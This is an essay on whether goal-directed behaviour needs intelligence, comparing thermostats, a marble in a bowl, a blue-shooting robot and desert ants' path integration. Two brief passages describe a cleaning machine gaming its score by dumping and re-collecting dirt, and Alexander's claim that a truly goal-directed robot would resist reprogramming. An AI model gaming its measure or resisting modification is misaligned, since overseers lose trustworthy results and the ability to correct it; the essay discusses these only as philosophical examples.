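# Does goal-directed behaviour require intelligence? Ants and thermostats as test cases

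## The question, and what "goal", "intelligence" and "influence" can mean

Goal-directed behaviour tends to reach or keep a particular outcome despite different starting points and disturbances. Household thermostats and foraging ants both show it. A thermostat set to 20 °C keeps a room near that temperature by running the heating longer when someone opens a window in January and less when the sun comes out. A desert ant wanders from its nest along a winding path until it finds food, then walks back in a more or less straight line. Although neither looks much like a person with a plan, in both cases an observer can name the outcome in advance, and it comes about again when the circumstances change.

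Biologists, philosophers and engineers have argued over three main questions about systems like ants and thermostats since at least the 1940s. What goals, if any, does an ant have? Is a system that reaches simple goals therefore intelligent? Must a system be intelligent to have large effects on the world, or is it enough to succeed reliably in a few kinds of encounter?

Much of the disagreement is about words. Two people may agree about every step an ant takes but disagree about whether it is trying to get home. One might use "trying" for any behaviour that reliably ends at the nest, while the other reserves it for behaviour guided by an internal representation of the nest. Watching where a few hundred ants end up would test whether they are trying in the first sense, but would provide little evidence about the second. The terms therefore need to be defined before the evidence can settle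 the disagreement.

### Three senses of "goal"

The philosopher of biology Okasha (2022) gives the most useful classification of goal attributions in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. He distinguishes three debates in which scientists attribute goals to living things, and in each debate a different kind of fact would make the attribution true.

In the oldest sense, a goal is an endpoint. An endpoint goal is an outcome that a system reliably reaches or keeps, whatever is inside the system. "The ant's goal is the nest" then means that the ant's foraging trips tend to finish there, however much they wind on the way out. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose view Okasha reconstructs, looked for two marks of such a goal: the system can reach the outcome by different routes and from different starting points, and it adjusts internally to stay on course when something disturbs it. His example was the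 human body, which holds the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. He added a further, somewhat obscure condition to avoid attributing goals to things like a marble, which comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl wherever on the side it is let go.

It is hard to identify a goal by where behaviour ends, because behaviour alone seldom shows which outcome is the goal. On an ordinary day, an ant that reaches its nest also reaches a dark hole, a familiar smell and the end of a certain length of walking, and any of these would fit what the observer saw. The goal may also no longer exist. Okasha mentions a salmon whose home stream has dried up. It still seems right to say the fish was heading for that stream, even though it can't reach it.

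Both difficulties are reasons to look inside the animal, which leads to the next sense of "goal". "The ant has a state inside it that stands for being back at the nest, and it walks as it does partly because of that state." The goal here is a represented goal, meaning an outcome that an inner state of the system stands for, where that state helps to cause the behaviour. The state need not be conscious. Okasha describes one way this could work, in which the system compares the state that represents the goal with its actual condition and then changes that condition to match.

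Researchers on animal minds usually ask for more than this. They test whether an animal acts from something like a belief and something like a desire. In one experiment that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson uses as an illustration, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then conditions the rat to dislike that food. If the rat keeps pressing anyway, the pressing is a habit. Dickinson also required that the animal be able to learn that the food has come to depend on a different action. Okasha thinks this is too strict, since a creature might act from desires without understanding what causes what. Either way, the standard is much stricter than Nagel's. People who judge behaviour by its endpoint count an insect flying towards a light as goal-directed, while people who study animal minds use it as a standard example of behaviour that is *not* goal-directed. The two groups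 can agree about what the insect does and differ only in what they mean by "goal-directed".

An animal's behaviour is a poor guide to which standard it meets. *Portia* spiders stalk prey by long detours, even when this means losing sight of the prey, and they seem to survey the ground before setting out. Okasha reports experiments that found no planning behind this. The spider follows a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view, and by doing so happens to take the most direct route.

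The remaining sense comes from evolutionary biology. A biologist who says that an ant goes home "because it wants the brood fed" is normally describing a function rather than the ant's desires. A trait's function is the effect for which natural selection kept it (or, in a machine, the effect for which a designer put a part in). Okasha gives the parallel case of honeybee workers, which eat eggs that other workers have laid. Biologists explain this by saying that the workers want the queen's offspring reared instead, which describes the function of the egg-eating as if it were an aim. Okasha is blunt that the bee does not really want anything, since its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid.

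Okasha defends talk of organisms' goals as useful because functions belong to individual traits, while goals belong to whole organisms, and most of an organism's traits do work towards the same end. But functions and goals are still different. A stag's antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. Even when a behaviour has both, the two can differ. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day, and the philosopher Larry Wright pointed out that varying artificial light can show that they are keeping the brightness around them steady. Natural selection favoured the movement for a different benefit that goes along with brightness. Wright took this benefit to be oxygen; Okasha thinks escaping predators is more likely. So "a certain level of light" and "not being eaten" can both be right answers to "what are the plankton aiming at?", in different senses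 of the question.

### Two families of definition of "intelligence"

"Intelligence" is harder to define. Hochberg (2023), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, treats it as a human construct for the ability to achieve goals, and notes that it has been defined countless times. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about seventy definitions. One encyclopaedia entry in their collection requires only the ability to adapt to the environment, which an ant surely has and a thermostat has on a generous reading. A dictionary entry requires the capacity to learn, reason and understand, which rules out a thermostat.

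The definitions of intelligence that matter most for simple systems are of two kinds. Both tie intelligence to reaching goals, but they differ on whether doing well at one goal is enough.

The success family goes back to John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes purely physical advantages. A bigger boiler warms the room sooner and longer legs get the ant home faster, but neither improves how the thermostat or the ant determines what to do. McCarthy also holds that intelligence comes in kinds and degrees, and he finds it in people, many animals and some machines.

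Richard Sutton, a computer scientist best known for work on learning from reward, accepts this definition and applies it even to simple systems. In *The Definition of Intelligence*, Sutton (2016) writes that a person, a thermostat, a chess program and a corporation all achieve goals to various degrees and in various senses. He argues that whether a system has a goal depends on the observer, because a system has a goal when it is more useful to understand it by its outcomes than by its mechanisms. A thermostat has the goal of keeping the temperature constant for the homeowner, but it has no goal for the engineer repairing it. Oddly, if intelligence is part of the ability to achieve goals, then whatever intelligence the thermostat has would also seem to depend on the observer.

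Definitions in the breadth family also require the ability to achieve goals to be general. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter reduce expert definitions to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then develop a formal measure of it. On this view, a device that does one thing superbly and nothing else is not very intelligent. In the summary of a talk at Stanford, Sutton (2023) moved in this direction by calling intelligence the "domain-independent part" of the ability to achieve goals. Changing that one adjective makes a big difference to whether a thermostat counts as intelligent, because its switching rule is a computation of a sort but is hardly independent of its domain.

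Ordinary usage does not clearly favour either family. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020) replies to a proposal by the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence by how a system copes when its knowledge and resources fall short. The reply argues for giving success at tasks somewhat more weight, partly because that is closer to how people apply the word to animals and human experts. That seems right but incomplete. People do call an animal clever for one impressive feat, but they also change their minds when it fails at a slightly altered version. Here, "intelligence" without qualification means the broad ability to reach goals across many different and new situations, and "narrow competence" means reliable success in one kind of situation.

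There is one more trap, the textbook phrase "intelligent agent". Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, define an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, such as motors or switches. Mathematically, an agent's behaviour is a function

f : P* → A,

where P* is the set of all possible histories of what the agent has perceived and A is the set of actions open to it. Nothing in this requires thought. A thermostat has a sensor and a switch, so it qualifies, and Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides adapted from the book, duly lists thermostats alongside humans and robots. But the thermostat gets in by stipulation. Nobody found anything out about thermostats in order to put them on the list. Russell and Norvig are clear about this themselves: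 they call the notion of an agent a tool for analysing systems, and remark that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", though little would come of it.

On their account, the program between sensor and actuator separates one agent from another. They rank the possible designs, and the lowest is the simple reflex agent, which acts only on what it currently perceives. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. "If it is too cold, switch on the heating" is a rule of the same form. A model-based reflex agent also keeps an internal state, which tracks things it cannot currently perceive. A driving program may need this to tell whether the car in front has just braked, because a single video frame can leave it unclear which red lights are brake lights, and comparing it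 with the previous frame helps.

A goal-based agent also has information about which situations are desirable, and works out which actions would bring them about. This makes it more flexible. A goal-based taxi changes its behaviour when given a new destination, whereas a taxi running on reflex rules can reach only the destination its rules were written for. A utility-based agent can also rank the ways of reaching a goal, so it prefers a quick and safe route to a slow and dangerous one. Learning can be added to any of these types of agent. A learning agent receives feedback on how well it is doing, measured against a standard it cannot alter, and modifies its own parts to do better.

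"Goal-based" on this ladder means having a represented goal. The reflex vacuum cleaner has an endpoint goal (both squares end up clean) but doesn't represent it. Russell and Norvig claim that under their assumptions, with a point for every clean square at every moment, no other program can be expected to do better. The vacuum cleaner's competence is narrow, though, because if it also loses a point for each movement, it does poorly by continuing to move between two clean squares. Russell and Norvig describe something similar in the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If the ball is taken away on the journey, the beetle continues and goes through the motions of plugging the entrance without it.

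### Influence and steering

None of these writers defines influence, so this report stipulates a definition. A system's influence is the difference it makes to how things turn out, compared with how they would have turned out without it. Influence in this sense doesn't depend on what the system is like inside or whether anyone would welcome the difference. A rockslide that dams a river and floods a village has far more influence than a thermostat.

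Steering is influence that favours a goal. A system steers if it pushes things towards a particular outcome and would have pushed towards the same outcome had circumstances been somewhat different. The rockslide has influence but does not steer. An endpoint goal is enough for steering, which does not by definition require a represented one. In Russell and Norvig's framework, an agent's actions cause its environment to pass through a series of states, and a separate performance measure scores those states as better or worse. Influence concerns only what the actions cause, while steering means that what they cause tends towards one end of some such score.

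The rocks reliably finish on the valley floor, as the marble does at the bottom of the bowl, but a reliable endpoint isn't enough to show steering. A comparison that the psychologist William James drew in 1890, and that Sutton took up in a 2001 essay, helps to explain why. An air bubble rising through water gets stuck under an upturned jar and stays there. A frog may also get stuck for a while, but it keeps trying until it finds a way round. James took this combination of a fixed end and varying means as the mark of mind. That is a larger claim than steering needs, but the idea works well enough as a rough test for steering. We can put something in the way and see whether the system finds another route to the same outcome. The rocks fail this test because they stop when they meet a ledge.

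How much a system steers is separate from how much influence it has. A thermostat steers the temperature of one building. It also burns gas, adds to a bill and warms the air outside, but this influence is not steering, because the thermostat would not correct any of these effects if they changed. Whether a system steers also depends on which outcome one has in mind. Russell and Norvig imagine a cleaning machine scored on the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift. It can do very well by cleaning the floor, tipping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The machine steers very well towards collecting dirt, but an owner who wanted a clean floor would have trouble seeing that it steers towards anything.

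## How a thermostat holds a temperature, and whether that gives it a goal

A thermostat's mechanism is simple enough to describe completely, and nobody disputes what its parts do. Any disagreement about whether a thermostat has a goal must therefore be about something other than the mechanism.

### Around the loop

An old-fashioned thermostat senses temperature with a strip made of two metals. The metals expand and contract by different amounts, so the strip bends as its temperature changes. When the room cools, the strip bends until it touches an electrical contact, completing a circuit that turns on the heater. As the air warms, the strip bends back until it leaves the contact and the heater stops. The room then loses heat through its walls and windows, and the cycle starts again.

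The dial fixes the set point, the temperature the thermostat should maintain. Turning the dial moves the contact, which changes the temperature at which the strip touches it. The thermostat therefore compares the actual temperature with the set point only by whether these two pieces of metal touch. A digital thermostat subtracts one number from another instead, but the feedback loop is the same.

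Engineers call this negative feedback because the measured gap between the actual and the desired state drives action that shrinks it. If an electrician wired the switch backwards, so that warmth turned the heater on, the feedback would be positive, and a warm room would keep getting warmer until the heater could heat it no further.

*The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, traces devices of this kind back to Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC. He needed a steady flow of water for a clock and got it by keeping the water in a vessel at a constant level. A toilet tank keeps its water level constant with a float. When the water is low, the float drops and opens a valve, and the incoming water lifts the float until the valve closes. The chapter discusses whether it is right to say that the valve closes itself. In a sense it is, since opening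 the valve eventually causes it to close. The causes run in a circle, but each one is an ordinary cause that comes before its effect.

One equation describes the heated room:

C · dT/dt = P · u − k(T − T_out)

In this equation, T is the temperature of the room and T_out is the temperature outside. C is the energy needed to warm the room by one degree, P is the power of the heater, and u is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. The constant k is the rate at which heat escapes per degree of difference between inside and outside. The room warms up when the heater supplies heat faster than it escapes through the walls.

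Suppose k is 100 watts per degree, the heater gives 3,000 watts and the set point is 20 °C. When it is 0 °C outside, a room at 20 °C loses 100 × 20 = 2,000 watts, so the heater has to run two thirds of the time to replace the lost heat. At −5 °C outside, the room loses 2,500 watts and the heater runs five sixths of the time.

No part of the thermostat calculates these fractions. To see where they come from, suppose also that warming the room by one degree takes a million joules, and that the heater comes on at 19.5 °C and goes off at 20.5 °C. (Real thermostats leave a gap like this to keep the switch from flickering.) At 0 °C outside, the room gains about 1,000 watts while the heater is on, so it warms by one degree in 1,000 seconds. With the heater off, it loses about 2,000 watts and cools by one degree in 500 seconds. The heater is on for 1,000 seconds in every 1,500, or two thirds of the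 time. At −5 °C, it is on for 2,000 seconds and off for 400, or on five sixths of the time. The thermostat has no outdoor sensor, so the weather affects the switching only by changing how fast the room warms and cools.

When it is −10 °C outside, the room loses 3,000 watts, which is the most the heater can supply, so the heater runs continuously. In colder weather, the room falls below the set temperature. At −15 °C outside, it settles at 15 °C, where it again loses 3,000 watts. The switch stays closed, and the thermostat does nothing more because it has no other way to warm the room. It also has no way to cool the room, so it can't hold the set temperature when it is 30 °C outside.

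A timer that runs the heater two thirds of the time, whatever happens, supplies 2,000 watts on average, and the room settles 20 degrees above the outside temperature. On a day at 0 °C the room is at 20 °C, and it is hard to tell the timer from the thermostat by watching only the thermometer on the wall. The difference appears only when something disturbs the room. At −5 °C outside, the timer lets the room fall to 15 °C. If someone leaves a window slightly open on a day at 0 °C, so that k rises to 120, the timed room drops to about 17 °C, while the thermostat keeps the room at 20 °C by running the heater four fifths of the time.

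### Finding out what the thermostat controls

Perceptual control theory, a theory of behaviour that William Powers began to develop in the 1950s, turns this observation into a test for finding the controlled variable, the quantity that a feedback system keeps steady. The tester guesses a quantity, disturbs it gently, and works out how much it would change if nothing opposed the disturbance. If the system cancels most of that change, the guess is probably right. The disturbance has to be gentle because a strong one would overwhelm the system and reveal little about how it normally works. Anyone can try a version of this at home by pressing a toilet's flush lever lightly for a few seconds and seeing that the tank refills even though it was never empty.

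If it is 0 °C outside and someone switches on a 500-watt fan heater in the room, the room would warm by 5 °C with the main heater on the timer. With the thermostat, the main heater runs half the time instead of two thirds, and the room stays at 20 °C. Room temperature therefore passes the test. The main heater's electricity use fails because it falls by a quarter and nothing brings it back up.

The controlled variable is actually the temperature of the sensor, so room temperature was a slightly wrong guess. On most days the two are close enough that the owner doesn't care about the difference. But if a candle near the thermostat keeps the sensor three degrees warmer than the rest of the room, the heater goes off when the sensor reaches 20 °C and the room is at only 17 °C (ignoring the little heat that the candle gives the room). The sensor stays at its usual temperature and the room gets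 colder. This example comes from the comments under *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Alexander, 2011), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, where a commenter addressed as Richard defends perceptual control theory.

Someone who didn't know about the thermostat would conclude that lighting a candle chills the room. Richard thinks psychologists make the same mistake when they treat a stimulus as the cause of an animal's response. In his view, the stimulus often disturbs something the animal is keeping steady, and the response cancels the disturbance. He blames this mistake for the weak correlations in psychology. Alexander doubts this explanation and attributes the weak correlations in social psychology to the noisiness of things like opinion formation. He says the only examples of the theory he has found concern simple motor tasks. The test for a controlled variable doesn't depend on who is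 right about people, because we can open a thermostat's case and check the answer.

### Purpose as negative feedback

The best-known argument that keeping a quantity steady gives a thermostat a purpose comes from the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. Their paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), proposed that scientists could study purpose in machines and animals in the same way, by looking at what goes into them and what comes out. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the idea grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that reduces the gap between the current state and an intended one.

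Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a goal, which they define as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. They deny that every machine is purposeful. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands do not move towards any particular final condition. People use guns for a purpose, but a gun fires just as well at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because reaching the target is part of how it works. On this account the thermostat is purposeful in the same way, but the heating timer, like the clock, is not.

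They then make the claim the paper is famous for: "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back." Their reason is that reaching a goal requires signals from the goal at some time. But they have just divided purposeful behaviour into a kind with feedback and a kind without. Their example of the second kind is a snake that strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim on the way. We can reconcile the two statements if we count the snake's seeing the frog before it struck as a signal from the goal. But they also mention a machine set to hit a luminous object although the machine is insensitive to light. That machine never receives a signal from its goal, unless we count what the person who set it could see. So the claim is either false of some of their own examples or too weak to require the kind of correction that a thermostat makes.

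The biologist Ernst Mayr, as Okasha reports, rejected the claim for a different reason. Mayr thought that feedback makes a process reach its endpoint more precisely but doesn't make it goal-directed. In his view, goal-directedness requires an evolved programme that starts the process and encodes the goal. Okasha finds the idea of a genetic programme doubtful, but Mayr does seem right that having a goal and reaching an endpoint accurately are different things.

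A system can have feedback and still miss its target. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light but turns too far each time. Every overshoot produces a stronger signal to turn back, so the swings grow until the machine misses altogether. They compare this to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordinating movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

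"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) also distinguishes systems that predict from systems that don't. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba just follows the source it reacts to. Like the amoeba, an ordinary thermostat doesn't predict. It would count as predictive if it started heating before a frost arrived.

The proposal was attractive mainly because it removed a mystery about goals, which had seemed to imply that a future event, such as a warm room at eight o'clock, could cause something at seven. What a thermostat does at seven depends on the position of its dial and the temperature of its strip at that moment.

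In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the 1943 paper's definitions. The paper defines behaviour as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings. Taylor pointed out that a perfectly static object would then exhibit behaviour if other things moved around it. He also noted that the paper never defines "correlation", on which its notion of a goal depends, and took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. If that is right, the definition of a goal excludes very little, since even a marble at the bottom of a bowl stands in a definite relationship to the bowl. Only the words "may be interpreted as" would exclude such cases, and the 1943 paper acknowledges that they are vague.

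Taylor also paraphrased negative feedback in his own terms, saying that the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. This is a fair description of a thermostat that doesn't mention a goal. Someone could therefore accept everything the engineers say about feedback and still think that calling the thermostat purposeful adds nothing to their account.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being drove it or suitable mechanical sense organs and controls guided it.

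If we only want to explain the car's path, it probably makes no important difference whether the car has a driver. When the man dodges left, the car turns left, and the same equations could describe its movement in either case. But a driver's purpose affects more than the path. She might intend only to frighten him, or she might brake when she recognises him, and the chase so far might not reveal either fact. We also know from the start that the car's purpose is to run the man down, so the example is a poor guide to the harder problem of discovering a purpose from movement alone.

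### The marble in the bowl

A marble released on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom. Any account of goals based on behaviour has to either explain why this isn't goal-directed or accept that it is.

In *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology*, Nagel (1977) wanted to exclude the thermostat from goal-directed systems. But it has both of his marks of a goal, which are plasticity (different routes to the same outcome) and persistence (internal adjustment to disturbances).

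The marble also has plasticity, since it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side. It seems to have persistence too, because it comes back when someone flicks it. The marble changes speed and direction after the flick, and it is hard to say why that isn't an adjustment, although one could object that nothing inside the marble adjusts.

An unheated room behaves in much the same way. With the heater off, the equation becomes C · dT/dt = −k(T − T_out), so the room drifts towards the outside temperature from any starting temperature, and drifts faster the further away it is. The timer merely raises this resting point by 20 degrees. If a burst of sunshine warms the timed room, the room returns to its resting point, just as the marble does after a flick. But a lasting change moves the resting point. The timed room settles at a lower temperature when the weather turns colder, and the marble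 settles at a new place when someone tilts the bowl. The thermostat, by contrast, keeps its resting point at 20 °C for any outside temperature between −10 °C and 20 °C.

Nagel's remaining condition, which he took from Gerd Sommerhoff, was orthogonality. Roughly, the quantities that work together to reach the goal must be able to vary independently of each other. The marble fails this condition because how hard gravity pushes it back depends directly on how far up the side it is, and nobody can change one without the other except by changing the bowl. The thermostat meets it because the heater's output depends on the room's temperature only through the device's wiring. If someone cuts the wire between the switch and the heater, any heater output can occur at any room temperature.

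Nagel's condition captures a real difference, but it needs a principled way to distinguish a change within a system from a change that makes a new system. Once the wire is in place, the temperature of the strip (and whether the heater was last on or off) determines the heater's output by laws as strict as those that govern the marble. We can say that the strip's temperature and the heater's output "can vary independently" only if we count cutting the wire as a change within the system, but changing the shape of the bowl as making a new one.

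The other option is to include the marble. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a broad range of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, and that keeps this tendency when disturbed along the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still arrives at the square root of two. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. A team building a house also qualifies, because the builders would replace a wall that someone removed overnight. Billiard balls bouncing around a table do not qualify, because moving one a few inches changes where they all end up.

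Flint says that a ball in a valley is an optimizing system on this definition, but he treats optimization as a matter of degree. The ball still reaches the bottom if we change its position or speed, but it stops rolling if we turn it into a cube. Adding a robot that has the goal of getting the ball to the bottom makes the system what Flint calls more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over barriers.

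He also asks how easily a tiny change would give the system a new target. To make a ball settle somewhere else, we have to reshape the valley, but we can make a room settle at 18 °C by changing one number stored in a digital thermostat. Another measure is how far we can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. We can separate the thermostat from the room it controls, whereas no part of the ball and valley corresponds to the thermostat. The thermostat is also the fragile part of the heating system, since the room recovers from an open door but not from a cut wire.

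The obvious objection is that this counts too many things as optimization. *Defining optimization* raises this objection, observing that most definitions will include anything with an attractor (a state towards which a system settles), although people are usually interested in optimization because it is unusual or impressive. It also considers an even more permissive case, in which someone looks at whatever a system did and declares that exact outcome its target. Flint's definition can handle this case, because a single history doesn't show that the system would have reached the same outcome from other starting points.

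The first complaint seems less serious than it sounds, because Flint doesn't claim that every optimizing system has a goal. He treats goal-directed agents as a smaller class, and says that a tree is an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent. His definition explains well how a thermostat resembles a marble and what more it can do, but leaves open whether that extra ability amounts to a goal.

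### Many goals, or none that exists

Okasha argues that attempts to define goals by behaviour have failed because none of them rules out the marble while also picking out a single goal and allowing for goals that a system never reaches or that no longer exist.

The thermostat illustrates how hard it is to pick out a single goal. The candle example showed that the device kept the sensor's temperature steady, rather than the room's. But if someone gently pushes the metal strip away from the contact with a pencil, at a temperature where the two would normally touch, the heater stays off until the room has cooled enough for the strip to bend back against the pencil and reach the contact. The sensor's temperature is now lower, but the strip's tip is in the same position as before. By the same reasoning that led us to choose the sensor's temperature over the room's, the thermostat is "really" controlling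 the tip's position.

A thermostat's behaviour supports the claim that its goal is to hold a piece of metal in place at least as well as the claim that its goal is to keep a room warm, though I don't think anyone would say the first. The reason to favour the second is the thermostat's function, which is a fact about its designer that no experiment on the device would reveal. Okasha concedes that it may help to ask what a system *would* do in other circumstances, but he thinks it better to stop relying on behaviour alone and appeal directly to the system's internal workings.

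The thermostat is also a mild case of the problem of missing goals, where the goal doesn't exist. On the day at −15 °C, the room never gets above 15 °C and no other room in the house is at 20 °C, yet it is still natural to say that the heating is trying to reach 20 °C. This is difficult for Rosenblueth and colleagues to explain, since they speak of signals *from the goal*. A torpedo may receive sound from a real ship, but a 20 °C room that doesn't exist can't send signals. The thermostat compares a measurement of the present temperature with a setting, which is there whether or not the room ever gets warm enough. For this reason, Okasha thinks the problem of missing goals defeats any definition that relies on feedback alone.

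His preferred alternative is an inner state that represents the goal. The dial seems an excellent candidate, because its position helps to cause the behaviour and the device compares the temperature with it. It is less clear whether the dial's position *stands for* 20 °C. That question bears on whether thermostats have beliefs, which Daniel Dennett and John McCarthy both wrote about.

I find another of Okasha's objections the most telling. If plasticity and persistence are the marks of a goal, human behaviour fits rather badly. A person may pursue something for a morning, then lose interest and do something else, which a thermostat never does. Yet most theorists count deliberate human action as goal-directed, and their reason can't be that humans are especially persistent.

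### The robot that shoots at blue

Alexander's essay describes a robot that seems to have a goal but, he argues, has none. The robot moves forward a little at a time and sweeps a camera around. If the amount of blue in part of the image passes a threshold, it stops, fires a laser at that spot and moves on. Anyone watching would say its goal is to rid the world of blue things.

Suppose we then put the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot fires through the hologram, to no effect, and ignores the projector. If we put a lens over its camera that makes yellow things look blue, it shoots at yellow things and does nothing to remove the lens. Alexander adds that if the robot had human-level intelligence in a separate module with no control over the laser, it would understand holograms but still shoot at them. He concludes that the robot is a "behavior-executor"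 and that the goal of reducing blue belonged to whoever built it.

Richard replied in the comments that knowing a machine's program is no more reason to deny it a goal than knowing that it consists of atoms. He considers the robot a control system whose controlled variable is the number of blue objects and whose set point is zero. Firing the laser reduces the error. In his view, the hologram shows only that the robot can't overcome some disturbances, like a thermostat on a very cold day. Alexander answered that the program contains only a stimulus, seeing blue, and a response, firing, and nothing that corresponds to the number of blue objects.

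Richard's best point is that we could say the same of a thermostat. If we take one off the wall and warm and cool it by hand, we see only a switch that opens and closes in response to temperature. It controls something only when its switch affects the temperature of its own sensor. Likewise, he says, the robot is a control system because it operates in a world where lasers destroy blue objects. He admitted that the robot was about as close to pure stimulus and response as an example could be, and Alexander took this as agreement that the thermostat controls something and the robot doesn't.

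I think Alexander is mostly right about this, though to see why, we have to look at what happens after each machine acts as well as at its program. The heater stays on until the sensor has warmed up, so the effect of the heating determines how long it lasts. The robot fires and moves on whether or not the blue has gone. If the object survives and is still in view at the next sweep, the robot will fire again, which is a loop of a kind, but a robot that keeps moving forward will soon leave the object behind. If we apply the test for a controlled variable by scattering more blue objects around, the robot will destroy some of those it passes, but nothing in its design makes up for the ones it misses.

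However, Alexander asks for more than control. He says a robot that really had the goal of killing terrorists would try to stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, because reprogramming it would leave more terrorists alive. For him, a goal has to stay the same across contexts, and a system that has one will protect it. Richard replied that this makes "goal" too large and fuzzy a concept to begin a science with. A thermostat does nothing about a candle beside its sensor or a person turning the dial down to 15 °C, so by Alexander's standard it has no more of a goal than a robot that doesn't resist reprogramming.

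## How a single ant finds its way home, and how it goes wrong

Biologists find out what a homing ant keeps track of by interfering with it and measuring where it ends up. Many of these experiments use *Cataglyphis*, a group of desert ants, and especially *Cataglyphis fortis*, which lives on North African salt pans with almost no landmarks. Wehner, Michel and Antonsen (1996) explain in *Visual Navigation in Insects* that these ants forage alone for other arthropods killed by the desert conditions, and never lay scent trails that they could follow home. A forager still returns by a direct path from excursions of up to 1,200 metres, according to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*.

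### A compass, a step counter and a running sum

The ant finds its way home by path integration. It keeps a running sum of the directions and distances it has walked, so it always has a straight route back. This requires a compass, a way to measure distance, and a mechanism that combines the two.

The ant's main compass is the sky. Light from a clear sky is polarised, so its waves vibrate mostly in one direction, and this direction varies across the sky in a pattern that depends on the sun's position. The ant detects the pattern with a specialised region along the upper rim of each eye. Wehner and colleagues think that the ant compares the sky with a simple built-in template, and that the match is best when the ant faces directly towards or away from the sun. The template is slightly wrong because it stays fixed while the real pattern changes as the sun climbs. This rarely matters, since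 an ant that sees the same sky on both halves of a short trip makes the same error each way, and the errors cancel. But if experimenters show it the whole sky on the way out and only a small patch on the way back, it sets off in the wrong direction.

The ant measures distance mainly by its own steps, and to a lesser extent by how fast the ground seems to move beneath it. It does not use effort as a measure. Wehner and colleagues report that carrying loads of up to four times its body weight did not change how far an ant walked before looking for the nest.

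The ant doesn't have to remember its route. If x is its distance east of the nest and y its distance north, then each time it walks a short distance Δs in a direction θ (measured anticlockwise from east), the sum changes to

x + Δs · cos θ and y + Δs · sin θ.

The way home, or home vector, is then (−x, −y). Suppose an ant walks 6 m east and 8 m north to a dead beetle. Its sum is (6, 8), so home is 6 m west and 8 m south. By Pythagoras' theorem, that is √(36 + 64) = 10 m in a straight line, roughly south-west. If the ant had wandered for 40 m before reaching the same beetle, the sum would still be (6, 8).

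Real ants are not quite this accurate. Müller and Wehner (1988), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis fortis*, found that the ants use an approximation with small but systematic errors instead of adding vectors exactly. They trained ants to run through a bent channel, then released them on open ground, where the ants set off at an angle to the true way home, erring towards the first leg of the outward journey. Our ant would therefore head a little too far south and cross its original eastward path short of the nest.

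Wehner and colleagues suggest that this may be an advantage, because the first leg is usually straight and familiar, and an ant that crosses it may recognise the landmarks. They also report that foraging ants move in a way that usually cancels out the errors on natural trips.

### Moving the ant

Suppose someone picks up the ant at the beetle and puts it down 5 m further east. It is now 11 m east and 8 m north of the nest, so the straight line home is √(121 + 64), or about 13.6 m. But the ant took no steps while it was being carried, so its sum is still (6, 8). It walks 6 m west and 8 m south and arrives 5 m east of the nest. Biologists call this spot the fictive position of the nest, where the nest would be if it had been moved along with the ant.

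Displaced desert ants do behave like this. Wehner and colleagues describe them walking parallel to their original way home for the original distance, then starting to search. *Ants' navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience* varied the length of the stored vector by catching ants at the feeder, halfway home or just outside the nest, with about 8, 4 or 0 m left to run. On unfamiliar ground, ants with more of the vector left ran further in the homeward direction. But ants with no experience of a familiar route appeared to run further than experienced ones, so the vector wasn't the only influence.

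*Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) reports that an ant carried by experimenters from the food to the nest entrance does not go in. Although the smell of the nest is there and nestmates are rushing in and out of the hole, the ant hurries away for the full length of its home vector. Its running sum resets to zero only once it is inside the nest. In *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis*, Andel and Wehner (2004) made homing ants run away from home by having them repeat a familiar route from feeder to nest after they had already arrived. This should work because an ant that has walked 10 m home has a sum of zero. If someone carries it back to walk the same 10 m again, its sum then corresponds to a position 10 m beyond the nest.

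Other ants recover sooner. *The balbyter ant Camponotus fulvopilosus combines several navigational strategies to support homing* describes an experiment in which ants were moved 50 cm sideways from a feeder only 125 cm from the nest. They first ran about 50 to 65 cm towards where the nest would have been if they had started from the feeder, then curved towards the real nest.

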